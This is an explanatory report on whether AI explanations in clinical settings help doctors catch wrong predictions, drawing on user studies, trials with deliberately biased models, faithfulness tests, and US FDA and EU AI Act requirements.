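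Much less is known about radiologists. Only 12% of the participants in Wagner and Schlippe's survey, about four people, worked in radiology. Most of the others are used to reading radiologists' reports, which may be why they liked them. A radiologist writes those reports, so she may have little use for another one. She probably needs a precise location to check on the image. Even an unfaithful bounding box can direct her to a possible nodule she had missed, because she can look for herself. To decide whether the model had a sound basis for its diagnosis, she would need a test such as covering the region and rerunning the model.

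People who approve a system for a hospital have to judge its behaviour over thousands of patients. They need to know whether it relies on shortcuts, which groups it fails and what happens when an X-ray is missing. They have time for masking tests, edited records and matched test sets, and they need explanations to be faithful more than readable. Few studies have looked at this group. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies and found 50 about supporting decisions but only one about auditing a model. In that one, health experts inspected an interpretable model and could remove any risk function that looked wrong.

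### Why a preference doesn't show that an explanation works

Of the 82 user studies in the same review, about 30 measured trust and 33 measured understanding, but only one measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. Two measured reliance, meaning how willing users were to hand over the decision. Studies usually measured understanding by asking participants whether they understood, and only two used a questionnaire to test their understanding of how the model worked.

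Many samples were also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Only four of the 82 systems used text and only two combined clearly different kinds of data, so there is little evidence that applies to a MIMIC model combining notes, images and measurements.

Participants can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that trust is linked to whether an explanation matches what participants expected, so participants tend to prefer plausible explanations. Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that the examples in their survey contained nothing obviously incorrect or irrelevant, so participants rated each method without seeing its worst output.

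Bergomi and colleagues checked fidelity and found that SHAP agreed with the model's prediction in all 50 cases. But SHAP values add up to the model's output by design, so this agreement is little evidence that SHAP attributed the prediction to the right inputs.

An explanation that clinicians like doesn't necessarily improve their decisions either. Half of the predictions shown to the clinicians in Pavia were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some of these cases may have been close calls. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so the explanations may not be the reason clinicians accepted wrong predictions.

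In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all kinds of explanation. With the most popular explanation, the box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The report could have helped in one published example, where the AI diagnosis is atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, but the report under it describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who read the report closely would have reason to doubt the diagnosis, even without knowing how the system reached it.

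## Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction?

An experiment can test whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction if researchers independently vary whether the AI's advice is right and whether the clinician sees an explanation. They then count correct diagnoses separately for right and wrong advice. Preference surveys, such as the one of 33 physicians and students, can't answer this question.

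The separate counts matter because an explanation can raise average accuracy while making errors harder to catch. In this invented example, clinicians use an AI to diagnose 100 patients, and its prediction is wrong for 20 of them.

| Clinicians see | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68 (85%) | 10 (50%) | 78% |
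| Advice and explanation | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82% |

Here, the explanation only makes clinicians agree with the AI more often. At these rates, it would raise average accuracy if the AI were wrong in less than a third of cases and lower it if the AI were wrong more often.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. The counts in the table slightly overestimate it, because clinicians working alone would also have made some mistakes. If they would have misdiagnosed 8 of the 20 difficult patients anyway, the wrong advice caused 2 additional misdiagnoses without the explanation and 6 with it. To measure how many mistakes the advice causes, researchers need a group that gets no advice, or a diagnosis from each clinician before and after the advice appears.

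Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI is no substitute for testing whether they notice its wrong predictions, because more trust is an improvement only when the AI's advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy in its title, but participants' trust ratings averaged 4.62 when the display explained how each feature contributed and 4.95 when it showed a standard clinical score. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher trust.

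### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this design. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

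According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes included no AI predictions, the next six included them, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. Of the six with predictions, three used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes two of the biases. One model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Both models gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

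Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Heatmap | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, but the interval is too wide to be sure. A full recovery of the lost 11.3 points is very unlikely, though the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of them or caused a small additional loss.

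The trial compares biased models with standard ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing wrong predictions with right ones. A biased model can be right when it predicts pneumonia in an 85-year-old, and standard models make mistakes too. The baseline vignettes always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes in the table, but not the comparison between clinicians who saw heatmaps and those who didn't.

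The heatmaps contained clues to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the explanation for the model biased about weight highlighted body fat. A doctor who understood either heatmap would have had good reason to disregard the prediction. But to understand the first, the doctor would have had to notice that it highlighted bone, connect low bone density with old age, and conclude that the model was basing its prediction on the patient's age.

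Heatmaps also added little in a smaller study of brain scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. These averages don't show how accurate the neurosurgeons were when the AI was wrong.

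### Boxes and comparison images

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for advice about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all in the US. Of these 220 physicians, 180 (82%) were still in training. Some saw local explanations, which were boxes around the abnormal region. The others saw global explanations, which placed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's and described the two as similar.

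Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses. The bottom row and the intervals are calculated from the published counts. They are approximate because the calculation treats every answer as independent, although each physician gave several.

| Advice | Local | Global | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
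| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 (4 to 11) |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 (−11 to 6) |
| All cases | 75.7% | 70.7% | +5.0 (1 to 9) |

The published analysis, which accounts for repeated answers, shows the same pattern. When the advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with boxes as with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, there was no clear difference (odds ratio 0.8, P = 0.39). Boxes therefore improved average accuracy, but there was no sign that they helped physicians catch errors.

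Physicians did badly when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. For an X-ray showing a pneumothorax on the left, 144 of 155 physicians gave the correct diagnosis when the advice identified it, but only 11 of 58 did when the advice was pneumonia. No group diagnosed the X-ray without advice, so it is unknown how many of the other 47 would have missed the pneumothorax anyway.

For both correct and wrong advice, local explanations also led to more "simple trust", a measure of how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. The measure has a weakness, because a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with a comparison image. They spent almost the same time on wrong advice as on correct advice, which is more telling than the difference between the two types of explanation.

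Radiologists seemed to sense some of the errors. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than correct advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.39 points lower. When the advice was correct, boxes helped the other doctors only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low.

Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none. The AI advice was also simulated. Three radiologists prepared the boxes and comparison images to resemble those of a good AI system.

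### Advice that was always right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested advice with and without an explanation in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from the United States and Canada. Each doctor reviewed eight MIMIC-CXR cases with diagnostic advice, four with arrows pointing to the abnormality and four without. About half the participants believed that the advice came from an AI, and the rest believed that it came from a radiologist. The analysis covers six of the eight cases.

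Doctors did better with arrows (odds ratio 2.30, 95% interval 1.37 to 3.85). Mean performance improved by 5.7% among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4% among the radiologists (P = 0.12). The radiologists had less room to improve because they were already close to the maximum.

The odds ratio of 2.30 probably overstates the effect of arrows for advice labelled as AI. The statistical model includes an interaction between arrows and the source of the advice, so with the usual coding, 2.30 applies to advice labelled as human. Multiplying it by the interaction, 0.57, gives about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI, but the interaction is uncertain, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.20.

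All of the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues scored a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. A doctor who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore shows that arrows increase agreement, but it can't show whether they help doctors spot errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because doctors in their earlier study of the same cases often did.

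### Does written reasoning do better?

A doctor can check written reasoning step by step, so it might reveal errors that a heatmap doesn't. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, not from MIMIC. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, including any mistakes.

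| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% for the first |
| Chain of thought and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

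The last column gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation shown with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought resisted wrong diagnoses better than those who saw a ranked list, but those who saw only a diagnosis did as well as the chain-of-thought group. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that a chain of thought helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the ranked list.

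The 7.2-point advantage over a bare diagnosis must therefore have come mainly from elsewhere. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. Radiologists also accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often (91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90%). The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, but it had no significant advantage when the team kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

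The ranked list's poor result is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors are less likely to think of a sixth. However, the wrong diagnoses differed between formats, so those in the list may also have been harder to recognise.

This newer study's results on overall accuracy are encouraging, but they don't change the conclusion about wrong predictions. Radiologists were no less likely to follow a wrong prediction when it came with written reasoning than when they saw only a diagnosis.

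### A tool that clinicians can explore

The explanations described so far were fixed images or text. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, a system that clinicians can explore. It plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists test results, ranked by an importance score that comes from attention weights. Clicking on a result adds its history to the chart. A language model writes a summary, and another screen compares the patient with others.

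Sixteen clinicians in three Chinese hospital departments took part. The 13 in nephrology (kidney medicine) estimated dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year, and the three in obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth. Each clinician assessed five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary record, and about half started with AICare.

Clinicians rated their confidence at an average of 3.71 out of 5 with AICare and 3.29 without it (P = 0.018). They also reported less mental effort with AICare. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one nephrology department, who were correct 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it (P = 0.62), a difference of four answers out of 40. Higher confidence without clearly better accuracy is a reason for caution, because clinicians who feel sure are less likely to check.

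The team deliberately included some patients for whom AICare's prediction was wrong, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for them. The model was wrong for two of the ten patients at that department, and each of the eight clinicians saw half of the ten with AICare, so they saw a wrong prediction only about eight times in total, which would leave very little to report. No clinician saw AICare's predictions without its explanations, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

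Screen recordings of 12 clinicians suggest that seniors examined the explanations more closely than juniors. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for the three juniors, and looked further down the list of risk factors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the AI's logic and juniors using its summary to organise their thinking. This is plausible, but three juniors are too few to represent junior doctors in general.

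Some clinicians did notice faults in the explanations. One chief physician pointed out that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease although the record had a value of zero for it. Another lost trust when the system ranked a blood test she thought was irrelevant highly. Neither observation shows that the predicted risk was wrong.

### Unfaithful, unreadable or unexamined?

An explanation can fail to expose a wrong prediction for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The explanation may be unfaithful, pointing to evidence the model didn't use. It may be faithful but hard to interpret, as when it highlights the ribs and the doctor doesn't recognise them as a sign of age. Or the doctor may never have looked at it. Better attribution methods would help only with the first problem.

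| Experiment | Unfaithful? | Unreadable? | Unexamined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Unlikely to be the main reason, since the heatmaps highlighted signs of the biases | Possible | Possible |
| Boxes and comparison images | Can't apply, as there was no model | Not tested | Some evidence from the time spent |
| Gaube and colleagues | Can't apply, as there was no model | Not tested | Not tested |
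| Spitzer and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| AICare | Not tested | Some evidence from interviews | Some evidence from screen recordings |

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues is the most informative because the researchers knew what the bias was. Its results suggest that making explanations more faithful would not be enough. But we can't tell from diagnostic accuracy alone whether clinicians misunderstood the heatmaps or ignored them. Jabbour stresses in the University of Michigan article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

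A follow-up question could separate these two reasons. Researchers could show the clinicians the same heatmaps again and ask what the model had relied on. Those who couldn't identify the bones or the patient's age would have found the heatmap unreadable. Those who could, but had followed the prediction anyway, probably hadn't examined it closely the first time. (Some may have understood it and still thought the prediction was right.)

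False explanations are another useful control. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's recommended insulin doses, had experts check the results for accidental plausibility, and showed them to clinicians without warning. If clinicians make the same decisions with true and false reasons, the content of the explanation isn't influencing them.

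Whether clinicians can spot an error from an explanation also depends on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed several explanations of an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check individual tumours and find local errors, but not assess how the AI had combined the tumours into a stage. Similarly, a heatmap on a MIMIC X-ray might expose a false finding, but not a mistake in how the model combined that finding with the notes.

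Even an explanation that a doctor understands can help only so much, because if it convinces her that the model is biased, she still has to make the diagnosis herself. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, disregarding the biased model would bring clinicians back to about 73% accuracy, their accuracy without AI.

### From a vignette to a ward

Wrong advice was common in these experiments. A quarter of the advice about boxes and comparison images was wrong, and half of the AI vignettes in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model. A good system on a ward might be wrong much less often, and doctors who have seen 50 correct predictions in a row may stop checking. Over-reliance could then be worse than in the experiments.

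Other differences suggest that doctors may notice more wrong predictions in practice than in these studies. As Gaube and colleagues note, participants knew that no patient would suffer from their answers. Most were also looking at unfamiliar cases on a website. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or change her mind the next morning. She may also learn from the AI's mistakes. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which users' trust in automated systems fell quickly after errors. Participants cannot learn this way in a vignette study that never reveals the correct diagnosis.

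In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules in a simulation meant to resemble their normal work. The team hypothesized that explanations would make radiologists use the AI's recommendations more often, which helps only if the recommendations are right.

The percentages from vignettes are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors on a ward would follow a wrong prediction. The difference between doctors who saw an explanation and those who did not is more likely to hold on a ward, because the artificial setting affects both groups. A hospital would still need to confirm it with its own staff and model.

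Testing whether explanations help doctors notice wrong predictions would take a large trial. Suppose doctors follow 75% of wrong predictions without an explanation, and a hospital hopes explanations will reduce this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the trial would need about 650 wrong predictions, split evenly between doctors who see explanations and doctors who don't. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, that means about 6,500 patients, and more if the same doctors treat many of them.

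## How could an unfaithful explanation harm a patient, and what prevents it?

An unfaithful explanation harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Because of it, a doctor could accept a wrong prediction or reject a right one, or a hospital could install a model with a hidden fault. The three cases below are hypothetical.

### Three routes to harm

A 58-year-old man with a blood clot in his lung comes to the emergency department short of breath. His doctor suspects a clot and is about to order a CT scan, but a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.85. The model based this prediction on the words "cough, ?pneumonia", which a nurse typed into the X-ray request before anyone examined him, but its heatmap covers a faint haze at the base of his right lung. The heatmap convinces the doctor that the model has found an infection, so she prescribes antibiotics, and the clot goes untreated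 until the next day. If the display had highlighted the words in the request, she would have seen that the prediction was based on the nurse's guess.

Bergomi and colleagues mention this problem as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. The wrong prediction might have misled the doctor without any explanation, so the explanation causes the harm only when she would otherwise have kept investigating.

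On a surgical ward, a model correctly warns that a 66-year-old woman may die, because her breathing rate has been climbing for six hours. The attribution method uses a badly chosen baseline and lists her height, 170 cm, as the main reason. Nobody had measured her height, so the software had filled in a standard value. Her doctor assumes the system has malfunctioned and dismisses the warning, so the staff recognise her sepsis four hours later than they could have.

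Unfaithful explanations could affect more patients by leading doctors to reject correct warnings than by leading them to accept wrong predictions, because most of a good model's predictions are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions are correct, and unfaithful explanations lead doctors to accept an extra 10% of the wrong ones and reject an extra 2% of the correct ones. Doctors would then accept 10 more wrong predictions and reject 18 more correct ones.

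In the third case, a hospital committee is considering a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The developer shows the committee 20 heatmaps, all of which highlight the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look. But the model relies on chest drains. It detects 90% of cases with a drain and 40% of cases without one. Since 80% of the positive X-rays in the test set show a drain, it detects 80% overall. The committee approves the model for the emergency department, where new patients don't have drains yet, and the model misses 60% of their collapsed lungs. The committee's mistake puts all of these patients at risk, even if no doctor in the department looks at a heatmap.

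### Has a patient been injured this way?

The concern that unfaithful explanations could harm patients rests on experiments. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers deliberately gave them incorrect computer marks, and they also cite the trial with deliberately biased models. Neither study documents an injury traced to an unfaithful attribution.

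Neither that trial nor the experiment with boxes and comparison images compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. A direct test would show doctors the same wrong predictions with either faithful or unfaithful explanations and count how many predictions they accept in each case.

A lack of documented injuries would be only weak reassurance, because such an injury would be hard to recognise. An investigator would need the exact explanation the doctor saw, the doctor's reasons for the decision, and the original input and model version, so that they could rerun the model with parts of the input changed. If the hospital hasn't kept all of these, the case will probably look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

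### The argument for relying on validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot justify decisions about individual patients.

They first point out that a heatmap marks a region but doesn't identify what in that region mattered to the model. A bright area over the lung could mean that the model used the haze, the outline of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. The doctor has to decide for herself which it was, and she will tend to assume that the model used whatever she would have used.

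The explanation is also an approximation with errors, and usually nobody knows how often it is wrong. When it looks strange, the doctor can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault, and a sensible explanation doesn't tell her whether the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that trust should come from thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and at other hospitals. They compare this to the way medicine accepts some drugs because of clinical trials, even though their mechanism is poorly understood. They warn against requiring explanations for clinical models, but accept that developers and auditors can use them to look for faults.

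Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an explanation produced afterwards gives users a false impression that they understand the original model, which remains the basis of the decision, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. They call this "ersatz understanding".

Validation may miss more faults than this argument suggests. The hypothetical pneumothorax model detected 80% of cases in its test set, and it might do equally well at a second hospital where patients with a pneumothorax also have drains. To discover the fault, somebody has to suspect that the model relies on drains and test it separately on X-rays without them.

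The comparison with drugs is also limited because a model's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or redesigns its admission form, whereas a paracetamol tablet is the same in every hospital. A trial of the model from two years ago may therefore no longer apply.

### Do explanations find faults, and do interpretable models avoid them?

Lago and colleagues say that developers generally want explanations because they help with debugging models. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example from brain scans. A model correctly classified an image as containing a tumour, but the explanation method, ReX, showed that the model had used the patient's eyeball. This flaw is common in brain imaging models, and it led developers to digitally remove eyes and skulls from the images before training.

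The example is convincing, and it doesn't contradict Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept this use of explanations. Unfaithful explanations also do less damage here. If a heatmap highlights an eyeball, the developer can cover the eyeball, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes, so a false alarm wastes an hour of her time. But if an unfaithful heatmap highlights the tumour, she has no reason to check, and the fault stays in the model. Explanations are therefore useful for raising suspicions about a model, but the committee in the pneumothorax example was wrong to treat normal-looking heatmaps as evidence that the model was sound.

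Bergomi and colleagues mention another reply, that high-stakes fields such as medicine should use only interpretable models. If a model adds up points for age, breathing rate and blood pressure, the list of points is the calculation, so it can't misdescribe the model.

A transparent model that adds up its inputs works well for a short table of measurements. X-rays and notes are harder, because a network first has to turn the pixels or words into something that can be added up. The named findings in a concept bottleneck model can carry hidden information, and the routing weights in one MIMIC-IV model don't reflect the size of the values they multiply. Even if the last step is transparent, designers still have to test the steps before it.

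A doctor can also misread an interpretable model by treating the factors that score points as causes of death. *Explainable AI in healthcare* observes that many people who want explanations need causal ones. But the cause of a model's answer is different from the cause of an illness. In the CHAI example, the eyeball caused the model's answer but did not cause the tumour.

Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* disagrees with Ghassemi and colleagues and calls the reason for a particular decision crucial information. That reason can be crucial if it is true. Ghassemi and colleagues seem right that a heatmap at the bedside can't justify a diagnosis, but some facts about an individual prediction are easy to establish. If the model still gives the man with the clot a 0.85 probability of pneumonia after the software removes his X-ray, then the X-ray wasn't necessary for that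 prediction. His doctor then has a good reason not to count the prediction as a second opinion on the image, though this test can't tell her what is wrong with him.

### Testing the explanation before anyone relies on it

The 2025 framework by Lago and colleagues can organise the tests under four criteria: consistency (similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity (their term for faithfulness) and usefulness. The results go on a scorecard, which also describes the explanation method, its intended users, its known failures and how researchers validated it.

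They tried the first three criteria on a network that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. They compared heatmaps from Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps, and Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network in turn and measures the effect. The heatmaps varied noticeably when they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity.

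The consistency test can mislead, because a network can reach the same answer from different evidence. If a little noise makes the network switch from using the lesion to using the surrounding tissue, a faithful heatmap should change too. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly consistent, whatever evidence the network used.

Part of the fidelity test is also questionable. The team removed the brightest region of the heatmap from the mammogram and reran the network. The prediction stayed the same in both published examples, but the team described one as showing higher fidelity because its heatmap changed a lot. An unchanged prediction suggests that the network didn't need the region, even if the heatmap changed. The team does say that testers should examine the model's accuracy as well as the heatmap.

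Testers can also run a "white box check", which applies the explanation method to a model whose workings are known, such as a decision tree, to see whether it finds the inputs that model uses. A method that fails on a small tree shouldn't be trusted on a large network, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

To test whether an explanation is useful, Lago and colleagues suggest having clinicians do a task with and without it and comparing their accuracy and speed. Speed is a risky measure because clinicians also get faster when they stop checking.

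The framework leaves developers to choose and justify a pass mark for each application. The number of test cases matters for that choice. If an explanation method fails for 5% of patients, a test on 60 patients has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, and a test on 20 has a 36% chance.

### Safeguards on the ward

A hospital should test the explanation method on the model it will install, using its own patients' data, because explanations can become less faithful on new patients even when the model stays accurate. Each test also needs a random control.

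Software can run a similar check for each patient and withhold an explanation that fails. For the man with the clot, covering the highlighted haze might have lowered the probability from 0.85 to 0.84, while covering a random area of the same size lowered it to 0.83. The screen would then have shown "no reliable explanation available" instead of the heatmap, and his doctor might have ordered the CT scan.

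Withholding explanations that fail the check can deprive doctors of a correct one, because a correct explanation can fail if a report contains the same evidence as the image. Doctors may also come to treat the presence of a heatmap as a sign that the prediction is right, when it means only that the highlighted area affected the prediction. The display should include a sentence explaining this, and testers should find out whether doctors understand it.

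Showing uncertainty helps with methods such as LIME, which can give different reasons each time they run on the same prediction. If breathing rate ranks first in nine runs out of ten, the software can reasonably list it first. If it ranks first in only four, the software should present several possible reasons or none. Stable reasons can still be wrong, so the faithfulness test is still needed. The same screen should also show the calibrated risk and list any missing inputs.

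After installing the model, the hospital should repeat the tests regularly on a sample of recent patients, and whenever it changes the model, a scanner or the format of its notes. It should also store each prediction with the explanation shown, the doctor's decision and the outcome. With these records, the hospital could check whether doctors accept more wrong predictions when they see an explanation, and an investigator could trace the cause of an injury. None of these measures makes a poor model safe, so the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues call for is still necessary.

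### What the United States requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless the law excludes it. The guidance now in force on this exclusion is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026. It isn't legally binding, but it describes how the agency interprets the law. It follows a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

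1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or laboratory instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

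A model that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are. Vital signs are less clear-cut, because the FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, but generally not routine readings taken at separate visits. In one FDA example that is close to the usual MIMIC task, software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response remains a device. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

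A model that uses only notes could meet the first criterion, and its developer would then have to consider the fourth. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends giving relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs, and says doctors will find it helpful to understand how the software applied its logic to this patient. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The National Law Review notes that the agency removed most of the language that had made such software fail the third criterion automatically, and now considers urgency under the fourth.

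These recommendations don't call for proof that an explanation is faithful. A developer could follow them without using any attribution method. A developer could also present a convincing but unfaithful list of reasons as the basis for a recommendation, and the doctor would then independently review the wrong basis. The framework by Lago and colleagues would address this, but it comes from a research paper by FDA staff, and the guidance doesn't require it. Software that still counts as a device must meet the FDA's other device rules, which this guidance doesn't set out.

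### What the European Union requires

The articles of the EU's AI Act that are relevant to explanation apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need a third-party conformity assessment and the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. Bergomi and colleagues overstate the Act's reach when they write, as many do, that it will require any AI system used in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the Act.

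| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hospitals must be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output. | 2 August 2028 for medical devices, 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against over-reliance and override it. | The same dates |
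| 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Covers Annex III systems only. | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations of individual predictions, but it requires only enough transparency to interpret and use the output. The words "where applicable" mean that a system may have no feature for explaining individual predictions. A developer could probably satisfy much of the article with clear instructions, a calibrated risk score and results for different groups of patients. Under Article 14, staff should take interpretation tools into account if they are available.

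Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, but only of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right doesn't cover every high-risk medical device. A patient whose X-ray goes through an ordinary diagnostic device has no claim unless the system also falls under Annex III. The Omnibus didn't change Article 86's starting date, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much patients can use the right before December 2027.

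None of the three articles mentions faithfulness or requires a test of it. An unfaithful explanation would arguably breach Article 13, because a hospital can't "interpret" an output correctly with the help of a false explanation. This reading seems reasonable, but it is an inference. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on these requirements and, by 2 September 2027, on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after release. Either document could recommend faithfulness tests.

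The rules for medical devices may also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where developers can skip parts of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, because medical device law already gives equal protection. Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a diagnostic device that was sold before August 2028 and shows misleading heatmaps, without the device ever having to meet Article 13.
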